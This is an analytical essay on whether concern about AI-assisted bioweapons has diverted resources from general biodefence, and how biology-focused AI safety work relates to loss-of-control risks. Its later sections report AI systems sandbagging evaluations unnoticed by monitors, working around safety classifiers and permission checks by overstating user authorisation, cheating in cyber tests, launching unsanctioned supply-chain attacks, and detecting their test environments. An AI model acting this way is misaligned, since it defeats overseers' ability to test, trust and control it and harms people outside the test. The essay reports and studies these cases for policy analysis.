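These points show that controls on AI will probably weaken over time, but they don't show that the controls are useless against skilled people now. RAND found that AI agents could begin using biological design tools, so a safeguard on the agent may also limit access to the tool. Moulange thinks AI helps moderately skilled people most, because novices fail anyway and top experts need little help. If so, the diversion argument understates how much safeguards on the best closed models matter for trained biologists.

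Moulange suggests giving a technical group twelve months to build the best possible safeguards for open-weight models and, if it fails, moving the resources elsewhere. This would limit how much effort goes into model controls.

### Who cut the programmes

If attention to AI had displaced general defences, the effect should be visible in their budgets. Think Global Health reports that the White House proposed large cuts to them in its budget request for fiscal 2026.

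| Programme | Proposed funding | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA, which funds the development of emergency vaccines and treatments | $654 million | −$361 million |
| Project BioShield, which buys the finished products | $725 million | −$95 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $750 million | −$215 million |
| Modernising disease surveillance | $328 million | +$30 million |

The request also proposed a "Biothreat Radar" to detect new pathogens within 24 hours, and made AI a priority at several agencies. Think Global Health describes a shift from international cooperation towards more centralised, national biodefence. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts, and BARDA and Project BioShield received slightly more money than before.

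AI safety could not have absorbed the $671 million that the request would have taken from BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile. CAISI had up to $10 million that year for every kind of risk, about 1.5% of that amount.

Other losses also have explanations that don't involve AI. In 2025 the health department cancelled about $500 million of BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, questioned how well they worked. The World Health Organization faced a $2.5 billion shortfall after the US withdrew its funding. The chief executive of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, blames donors for moving aid money into conventional defence. Parts of the main US preparedness law lapsed a month before Biden's order on AI.

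The White House's biosecurity staff shrank under Trump and began to recover in 2026, when officials became worried about AI. In that case, attention to AI seems to have helped.

The AI framing could still have diverted advocacy from general defences. Some of the people who lobbied for model testing might otherwise have fought harder for vaccines, but nobody can measure that. Think Global Health also objects that public health bodies have little say in the new rules. The WHO, for example, gives technical advice on AI governance but makes none of the decisions. A health agency could therefore lose influence even if its budget stays intact.

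### What biosecurity groups and AI companies ask for

There is more evidence of a shift in agendas than in budgets. The new fellowships, for example, focus on AI. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine strategies from RAND that mostly concern access to information and materials, or signs of misuse. They include public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

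But many organisations have added AI without dropping their older work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to the programme's fifteen existing technology priorities. RAND published the nine strategies and also the study of respirators and airport sewage. Gifts from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds AI safety, partly paid for Patel and colleagues' study.

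Reports that start from AI often recommend general defences. The Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues has about 33 pages on prevention, including AI models, data and synthesis screening, and about 87 on detection, attribution, response and resilience. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from exercises about an AI model that helps people make viruses, and proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, among other measures.

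AI companies have also moved towards general defences. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote mainly about controls on its own models and added a short list of outside defences. A year later, it published a plan that covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats and mentions respirators and clean air. The plan says AI should strengthen existing surveillance institutions, "not displace them".

It is less clear how much money will follow. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* promises at least $1 billion over a year for curing diseases, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes, so biosecurity will get only part of it. When Wiblin asked in January 2026 whether people were building defensive technologies, Moulange said they were "barely starting".

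Attention to AI may also favour some general defences over others. The six investments the commission proposes under its AI priority include surveillance, diagnostics and tracing a pathogen's source, but not respirators or ventilation. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will work on detection, vaccines and treatments. Edward You, a former FBI agent, argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that using AI in solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threats it poses.

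AI can help analyse sewage data or design a vaccine, so those projects appeal to AI companies and their funders. Stockpiling millions of existing respirators takes money and storage space but little AI. The diversion argument is most convincing for measures like this, because they could be neglected even if AI companies kept all their promises on biodefence.

### Which measures help against which threats

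| Measure | Natural outbreak | Accident | Attack without AI | Attack with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | No | Slightly | No | Yes, while attackers lack an unprotected model |
| Limits on sensitive biological data and design tools | No | Slightly | Slightly | Yes, for anything not already public |
| Synthesis screening | No | Slightly | Yes, if the attacker buys DNA | Yes, though AI designs may evade it |
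| Laboratory oversight | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Tracing a pathogen's source | Can rule out an attack | Yes | Yes, and may deter | Yes, and may deter |
| Pathogen-agnostic surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Respirators and indoor air cleaning | Yes, if airborne | Yes, if airborne | Yes, if airborne | Yes, if airborne |
| Rapid vaccines and treatments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

General defences help in every column, but they start to work only after people have been exposed. Bray compares them with smoke detectors, which cities adopted without banning matches. But cities also outlaw arson and restrict who can buy explosives, because a detector cannot stop a fire from starting. A safeguard that prevents even one release could save people whom even the best surveillance would have been too late to help.

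### Turning attention to AI into preparedness

Huminski himself suggested that policymakers use the interest in AI to build support for disease monitoring, stockpiles and pandemic exercises. Tabarrok argues on economic grounds that AI makes already worthwhile preparations more valuable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert thought more capable models could raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. If, for illustration, a natural epidemic of similar size had a 2% chance each year, the total risk would rise from 2.3% to 3.5%, making a defence that works against both kinds about 50% more valuable. More than half of its value would still come from natural epidemics.

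Politicians may not follow that logic, since announcing a rule for AI companies is easier than maintaining a stockpile for twenty years. Tabarrok therefore prefers measures that need little ongoing attention, such as vaccine libraries and public warning triggers.

AI companies' support for general defences brings money and political access, but it also suits the companies, because they can support sewage monitoring without delaying a product. Bray argues for detection in place of restrictions on AI. If legislators accept that argument, general defences could instead draw effort away from model safeguards.

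Synthesis screening is the usual example of a measure that serves both biosecurity and AI safety, because it works whether or not an attacker uses AI. But it prevents attacks and does not help once an outbreak has begun. The AI executives who signed the open letter of June 2026 used their influence to support screening and record-keeping, neither of which would protect against a natural pandemic.

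## What biosecurity risks by resting its case on AI uplift

Biosecurity could lose the support it has gained from concern about AI if people stop believing the claims about AI. Suppose a group tells legislators to require DNA screening because chatbots help people develop biological weapons. If the legislators later decide that the group exaggerated, they may drop the screening requirement, even though specialists were asking for it more than a decade before ChatGPT existed. Disease surveillance and stockpiles could also suffer if the same group is asking for them.

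False alarms have damaged trust in biosecurity before. BioWatch, a federal programme to detect biological attacks on cities, often reacted to naturally occurring microbes, and the Federation of American Scientists says these false positives undermined trust in the system.

Uplift claims could fail in a similar way if the evidence is weak or if journalists and officials misreport it. A long period without an attack could make even reasonable warnings look foolish. AI could also become a partisan subject, leading people to judge biosecurity measures by their party's position on AI regulation. Better trials would fix weak evidence, but they wouldn't win over a party that associates a measure with its opponents. DNA screening has already faced this problem to some extent, losing its legal basis in 2025 when President Biden's AI order was revoked.

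### The dispute over open models

In 2023, some policy researchers used the uplift claim to argue that future models might be too dangerous to release openly. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Supporters of open models asked for evidence.

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay from late 2023, gave the harshest answer. It proposes two tests for AI uplift: a model must provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and lacking that information must be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. The essay compares this with nuclear weapons, where governments control uranium but not physics textbooks.

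The essayist then followed every citation on biological risk in a GovAI paper about open models. The citations led mainly to summaries by Anthropic, whose data outsiders could not see, and to the MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group. The essay calls them "a facade of evidence rather than evidence". It also criticises a follow-up experiment with an open model, which also lacked a group using only Google. The essay points out that if "Google search" replaced "LLMs" in one of that paper's main arguments, the argument would support banning search engines equally well.

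The essayist was also suspicious of the funding. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the MIT paper's authors worked, and at least $5 million to GovAI. The essay leaves open whether Open Philanthropy overlooked the missing control groups or wanted research that would support a policy it already favoured.

Academics made a calmer version of the argument. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) said that researchers should measure marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as web search. It found that most past studies of misuse had not clearly done so. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four early studies of chatbots and attack planning. None of the three that compared chatbots with the internet showed a statistically significant increase in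 risk. The review concluded that popular concerns were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". Some of its authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that release open models and could lose from restrictions on them.

The critics were largely right about the evidence available in 2023, and several people who replied to the essay agreed. One researcher on the follow-up experiment conceded that a comparison with Google would have made it more rigorous, and that the experiment did not show that current open models increased the risk. But he or she stood by the warning about future models, arguing that a model that can tutor a drug researcher can also tutor an attacker. Other readers objected that the essay had misdescribed the GovAI paper, which had not called for a ban on existing models and said in a footnote that it did "not claim that existing models are already too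 risky".

Later trials included the missing comparison, with mixed results. Novices with AI did much better at biology tasks on a computer than novices with only the internet, so the models did offer something hard to get elsewhere. In a real laboratory, novices with AI completed the main tasks no more often than those without it, which makes it less clear that a lack of information was the obstacle. The laboratory trial also weakens the suspicion about funding, because an AI industry body and a fund concerned with pandemics paid for it and its main result was not alarming.

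### What laboratory practitioners say

A 2026 series in the newsletter Second Thoughts makes a different criticism. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* explains why attacks are rare in terms of motive, access and skill.

On motive, she argues that germs are bad weapons because an attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating one's own side would reveal the plan. Bombs and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so it may not make biological weapons any more attractive by comparison.

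Access is harder to measure. Two experts gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more if the private sector is included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and narrowed that to 40 to 70 by assuming that one in ten had the rarest know-how, one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough.

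The two estimates differ roughly a hundredfold, so practitioners are far from certain how strong these barriers are. Montague's low figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700, if AI gave everyone in his pool the rare know-how and changed nothing else.

The second essay, Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, compares laboratory biology with plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching an expert and failing repeatedly. She thinks tests of AI models may therefore measure the wrong thing. But even her most sceptical interviewees expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make this expertise easier to pass on. A reader who had worked with DNA called the argument a slight exaggeration, saying that most of the work does not need perfect technique.

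Moulange gives a stronger reply on the 80,000 Hours podcast, citing the Virology Capabilities Test. The test measures the ability to work out why experiments have gone wrong, a skill that is supposed to take years of practice, and AI models beat both individual virologists and teams. He concludes that tacit knowledge can no longer count as a permanent barrier, and says that some sceptics he meets at conferences have never heard of the test. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggests that people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect many scattered facts, whereas a model can connect them without that experience.

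Moulange acknowledges that a written test can't measure physical skill. He recorded the interview a month before the laboratory trial appeared, and the trial supports Olvera's view of novices. But Moulange doubts that novices are the main danger. He worries more about trained biologists, who already have much of the skill and sometimes the access that Olvera describes, and who are held back mainly by a lack of motive.

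There is encouraging evidence that few trained biologists want to carry out an attack. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Moulange responds that intent is low but not zero, and that the Soviet Union very probably produced large quantities of smallpox as a weapon.

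A blogger, oliviahelens, disputes the economics in *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, pointing out that biologists synthesised a poxvirus for $100,000 in 2017, whereas a new vaccine or antiviral costs billions. The comparison shows how expensive defence is, but it leaves out the biologists' training and the cost of turning a virus into a weapon.

Olvera also argues that most of the people who understand the risk best do not write about it publicly. Advocacy groups write about it instead, and she says "their incentives push them toward focusing on worst-case scenarios". That is a fair warning about groups that raise money by describing danger, but their incentives do not show that their claims are false, and practitioners who don't follow AI can also be wrong.

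### What a quiet decade would show

In 2023 Amodei warned senators that AI without safeguards might supply all the missing steps in biological misuse within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026 without a major attack. He was forecasting what AI could do rather than whether anyone would use it, but few people will remember the difference. By February 2026, War on the Rocks was describing his forecast as a prediction that AI could offer step-by-step instructions for designing lethal pathogens.

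Years without a large human-caused epidemic are only weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk of one. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable models. Even at the higher rate, a decade would pass without such an epidemic 86% of the time (0.985<sup>10</sup>), compared with 97% at the lower rate. A decade without one is therefore only about 1.13 times as likely if AI has added no risk as if AI has multiplied the risk by five.

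An epidemic in any given year would be five times as likely at the higher rate. At these rates, it would take about 130 years without an epidemic to outweigh the evidence that one epidemic would provide for the higher rate. Politicians will probably question the threat sooner than that.

Amodei's more recent warning avoids this problem by setting no date. He wrote in January 2026 that, if many malicious people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". A period without attacks can't disprove that, but for the same reason the warning is less useful for deciding how much to spend now.

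### How officials and the press present the evidence

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, an article sponsored by the US State Department, describes how the MIT exercise reached governments. The journal Science reported it, and many other outlets followed. Vox warned that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". By November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was warning that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. The article argues that the claimed risk was still hypothetical and that the attention could distract from other biological threats.

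Official statements also conflicted. In his October 2023 executive order, Biden treated the combination of AI and biotechnology as a pressing risk. Three months later, as Peppin and colleagues note, NSCEB wrote that language models did not at that time "significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon".

RAND's message changed just as quickly. According to DailyAI, RAND reported in October 2023 that models could assist in planning and executing an attack, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that the report ignored the hard laboratory work. In January 2024, after a trial with 15 teams found no significant difference, RAND announced that models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" (quoted in Walsh, 2024). A trial that small could not establish this, so RAND overstated a reassuring result.

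In the most prominent recent example, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) reported on more than a dozen conversations, shared by scientists, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude discussed how to obtain genetic material, turn it into a weapon or release it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired to test an unreleased chatbot, said it had described an attack on a transit system and offered information he hadn't thought to ask for. Another scientist received 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, though the instructions were not entirely accurate.

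The companies replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to rebuilding a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could do it, but he too was concerned about experienced people.

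These transcripts are good evidence that chatbots will discuss subjects that many biosecurity specialists think they should refuse, but weak evidence of uplift. Experts asked the questions, and the article does not report how many other conversations produced nothing alarming or whether anyone tried to find the same material with a search engine. A confidentiality agreement prevented Relman from naming the chatbot he had tested, so readers cannot check the most frightening example.

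The article was fairly careful. It said that most experts think a major catastrophe is unlikely, and it mentioned research finding that chatbots do not help novices much with the full range of work needed to make a virus. Some retellings left this out. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the plans "actionable", which the companies disputed. Its summary omits their replies and the experts' doubts. A specialist newsletter, *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)* (2026), recommended the story without mentioning the disagreement. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, included the objections when it discussed the transcripts in August.

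The same newspaper's coverage of Anthropic's five cases in September shows how a reviewer can go further than the evidence. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had reviewed the report, nevertheless called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". If the scientists turn out to have been working on vaccines, critics will probably remember his description rather than Anthropic's uncertainty.

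### If an attack does involve AI

Playing down AI is also risky, because reassurances can quickly go out of date. Peppin and colleagues reported in December 2024 that current models did not appear to pose an immediate risk. Five months later, Anthropic released a model for which it could not rule out dangerous uplift.

Biological design tools have also advanced. A National Academies report of March 2025, cited in War on the Rocks, found that AI systems could not design self-replicating pathogens from scratch. That September, researchers reported using a model called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and several worked in the laboratory. This did not contradict the report, because the researchers had started from known viruses and the new ones do not infect people. But anyone who had told the public that AI could not design a working virus would have had to correct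 that claim within six months.

An actual attack would do far more damage to a field that had dismissed the danger. In 2025, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a doctor and accused him of preparing a toxin for an Islamic State attack. An investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search for advice. OpenAI said that, according to public reports, he had sought information already available online.

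A suspect's chat history can show that he used a chatbot, but not whether he needed it. After a successful attack, few people would wait to find out. They would ask why biosecurity experts had told them not to worry, and those experts would have less influence over the response when it was most needed. The Federation of American Scientists therefore warns policymakers against assuming either that impressive chatbot answers mean real ability or that today's obstacles will last.

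### Making the case without uplift

Some advocates now argue for the same measures mostly on grounds other than AI. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, presents DNA screening largely as a matter of fair competition. Responsible suppliers pay for checks that their competitors skip, and a rule covering everyone who sells to American customers, including Chinese suppliers, would end the competitors' advantage. She mentions AI as one reason to improve the screening software.

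The argument that screening is good for business appeals to people who distrust warnings about AI, but it would fail if screening turned out to slow deliveries or drive customers abroad. The older security argument is more robust, because a company that sells dangerous DNA to strangers is a hazard whether or not screening is good for business.

The open letter of June 2026 relied on that argument. Sayash Kapoor, who signed it, had co-written the review by Peppin and colleagues. He could doubt that chatbots gave attackers meaningful help and still want DNA suppliers to check their orders.

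The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that the vast majority of measures to reduce biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". Steph Batalis of Georgetown University agreed that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would achieve the most for the money. Both can make the case for screening or better public health without showing that chatbots increase biological risk.

Controls on AI models, such as a filter on a chatbot's biology answers, a capability threshold or a limit on open models, make sense only if AI could help an attacker. Manheim suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of training data, which he admits would make models less useful for some research. Advocates of such measures have to argue that AI provides uplift, but they can state which models and users the evidence covers, what resources the comparison group had, and whether the claim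 is about present or future systems.

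## What AI safety gains and loses by concentrating on biology

People who wanted governments to act on advanced AI had their own reasons for starting with biological weapons. Amodei, for example, hoped that addressing nearer dangers like these would prepare legislators to address loss of control over AI. Critics argue that biology and other kinds of misuse have drawn needed attention away from loss of control.

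### A threat that officials understand

Biology got officials' attention. TIME reports that Casagrande's box of test tubes made a strong impression on security officials. It cites Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which made chemical and biological defence a priority, as one sign that policymakers took note. EconoTimes reports that Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, warned in his annual threat update in October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat.

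Concern about weapons also brought in testers with security clearances, most clearly at CAISI. These testers can't publish most of what they learn, so outsiders have to take the value of the partnership largely on trust.

Officials who worry about biological weapons don't necessarily worry about loss of control, and the House bill on CAISI doesn't mention it. Britain's institute works on both. A month after it dropped "safety" from its name, AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* set out technical work on misuse and loss of control. By February 2026, its fund for alignment research had reached £27 million and was supporting 60 projects. The institute's security mandate evidently allowed this research, though the government might have funded it without that mandate.

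### Thresholds that testers can check

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that misuse may be easier to evaluate than misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Researchers can use an uplift trial to check whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, but to test for misalignment they need to know how the model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being observed.

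Developers have also explained their thinking more fully for biology than for other risks, though still not in much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI said it had a threat model for each main category of risk but published no details. Biology was a partial exception, because OpenAI had described tests covering five stages, from the first idea to release. From February 2026, Anthropic's policy put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of its system cards.

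Tests for misalignment can still give conflicting results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But in UK AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be true because the scenarios differed, but neither would make a dependable threshold.

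This problem also affects biological tests, so even a developer that cared only about biological weapons would need research on loss of control. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without its monitors noticing. If a model did that on its own initiative, testers couldn't rely on a low biology score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that monitoring found no instances of such behaviour.

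### Practice with safeguards

Amodei's idea that biology would serve as practice has held up well for cyberattacks. In 2026, after only a few days of test results, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* applied the same caution to hacking that Anthropic had shown over biology in 2025. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it already had a vetted-access programme to relax the safeguards for life scientists, while cybersecurity specialists had to wait for theirs. The Congressional Research Service notes that OpenAI also runs competitions to break its biology filters, with up to $50,000 on offer in the latest one. OpenAI could run similar competitions for other risks.

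Biology is much less useful as practice for preventing loss of control, because a biology filter guards against the user, whereas a misaligned model might itself try to get past the controls. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

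### Where the testing effort goes

Developers and institutes don't publish how they divide staff and computing power among risks, so outsiders have to infer the split from published documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the threats that twelve companies' policies cover. The contents pages of Anthropic's system card, the UK institute's blog and OpenAI's overview of Astra give a rough idea of priorities in 2026.

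| Document | Biology | Cyberattacks | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies of 12 companies, December 2025 (METR) | 11 policies | 11 policies, counting one that covers malware | 3 policies |
| System card for Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (Anthropic) | 16 pages, including chemistry | 14 pages | 49 pages |
| 41 blog posts, 2026 to late October (UK AISI) | 2 posts | About 10 posts | About 10 posts |
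| Seven main safety points on Astra, September 2026 (OpenAI) | None | 1 point | 3 points |

The policies support the critics, because only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control. Magic and Microsoft did cover related dangers, though, such as a model that copies itself or acts with great autonomy. Six policies covered AI that automates AI research.

Biology is less prominent in the documents from 2026. Anthropic's alignment assessment is three times as long as its section on chemical and biological weapons, and even its 27-page section on the model's own welfare is longer. Page counts are a crude measure, since a laboratory trial can take months and fill a page or two, and the alignment pages also cover ordinary factual errors. UK AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish its full methods, so its blog probably understates its work on biology.

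Widely used public benchmarks have neglected loss of control, but a focus on biology is not the reason. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice lists. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned made-up facts and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for everything else, including biology. The six benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning, so they reveal little about developers' private tests. Benchmarks for AI agents are more balanced. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 of them and found that six were mainly about autonomy and control and four mainly about misuse.

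More tests for loss of control would not be enough unless the tests also improved. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds converging support for some of the properties that could lead to loss of control and mixed evidence for others. It warns that many evaluations don't clearly define what they claim to measure. Virologists who now test chatbots could do little to fix that, because testing for biological risk and testing for loss of control need mostly different specialists. The two kinds of testing do compete for engineers, computing and the short time before a release.

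### Refusals and secrecy

After the UK institute changed its name, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) criticised focusing only on misuse, comparing it to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot but not whether the plane is safe. Customers may get a similarly narrow idea of safety, because they notice it mainly when a model refuses. Refusals caused by Fable 5's broad biology filter, for example, could not show whether the model would stay within its instructions on a long task.

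In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. No malicious user was involved, so there was no malicious request for the model to refuse.

The institute discovered this fault while testing for misuse, however, so the two kinds of work overlap as well as compete. It also found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. In these tests an agent has tools and a long task, which can reveal misbehaviour that a list of biology questions would not. Cyber testing therefore prepares evaluators for loss of control better than most biological testing does.

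Biosecurity has good reason to keep secrets, but secrecy stops outsiders from checking many of the claims about uplift. There is less sign that secrecy has spread to research on misalignment. The UK institute, for example, disclosed its own incident, named the model, and described the security changes it made afterwards.

### Resting the case for regulation on one kind of attack

According to Kaelber, Anthropic's disclosure that scientists had evaded its controls intensified the debate over slowing AI. Concentrating on biology can also weaken the case for regulation. Peppin and colleagues asked whether the evidence justified the resources devoted to biological risk, which had featured at the international AI summits in Britain and South Korea. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. If legislators think AI rules exist mainly to prevent such attacks, opponents can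 use a reassuring laboratory trial to argue against AI rules in general.

The leading developers now give several reasons for regulation. The framework Anthropic proposed to governments in June 2026 covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, so doubts about the biological risk would not affect most of it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) uses biology as a precedent instead, so its argument doesn't depend on chatbots helping anyone make a pathogen. It groups advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and dual-use life sciences research, and proposes that AI developers report incidents under rules that mirror those in the other fields.

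### How far the comparison with pathogens holds

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the four laboratory biosafety levels. Laboratories take more precautions with agents that spread easily or cause severe disease, and err on the side of caution when they lack data. Anthropic took the same cautious approach with Claude Opus 4.

The comparison also applies to the people who test models. A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens can accidentally release one, and the UK institute's agents similarly acted on people outside its test environment. The institute responded by improving containment, much as a laboratory would.

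A classification usually stays valid longer in biology than in AI. Known viruses usually change slowly enough for a laboratory to keep the same precautions for years, whereas developers release new AI models every few months. A single model's abilities can also change with new tools, further training or more computing power. UK AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

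Unlike a virus, an AI agent may also recognise that it is in a laboratory. In April 2026 the institute reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment with measures to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this might also work out when it is being tested and behave better than usual.

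AI has no equivalent of biology's general defences, such as respirators. Pathogens attack bodies, which doctors understand fairly well, but an AI system acting against its operators might work through computer networks, financial markets or people it persuades, and no single barrier would block all three. Laboratory workers also have a personal reason to follow safety rules, because they may be the first to fall ill.

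AI developers shouldn't copy biosecurity's reliance on lists of known dangers, which AI is making less dependable. *Perspective* (2025) suggests that biosecurity should learn from cybersecurity, where defenders stopped relying on a strong perimeter and began to assume that attackers would get in. That approach probably suits AI too, since it doesn't require classifying every threat correctly in advance.

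### The shift of 2026

Biology is no longer at the top of the AI safety agenda, but it remains on it. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic, citing incidents in cyber evaluations, raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". But Anthropic kept its biological safeguards, and the frameworks that it and OpenAI published in 2026 both list biology alongside cyberattacks and loss of control.

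The UK institute published two biological studies that October. One found that leaving dangerous data out of training worked for open protein models, though further training might undo the effect. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which would make restricting access to the originals less effective.

Cyber and alignment testing grew while the biological safeguards stayed in place, which suggests that biology was not crowding out work on other risks. Cyber testing also had its own advantages, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can often check whether an attack worked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Concern about hacking would have grown even without the focus on biology, but companies had already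 tried out many of the safeguards on biological risks.

Concentrating on biology helped less with loss of control, which most company policies still left out in December 2025, partly because it is hard to test for. But Google DeepMind had written thresholds for misalignment, so other companies could at least have tried.

AI that automates AI research will be harder to govern with methods from biosecurity, because the developer is also the user. Filters and customer checks keep dangerous abilities from outsiders, but they don't stop a company from using its own model to build the next one. Anthropic judged this risk low for Mythos 5.1, which remained well below its human researchers in ability, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that. OpenAI has introduced an alignment evaluation that can stop its own staff from using models like Astra. The closest biological precedent is the safety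 review that some experiments must pass before a laboratory begins work.
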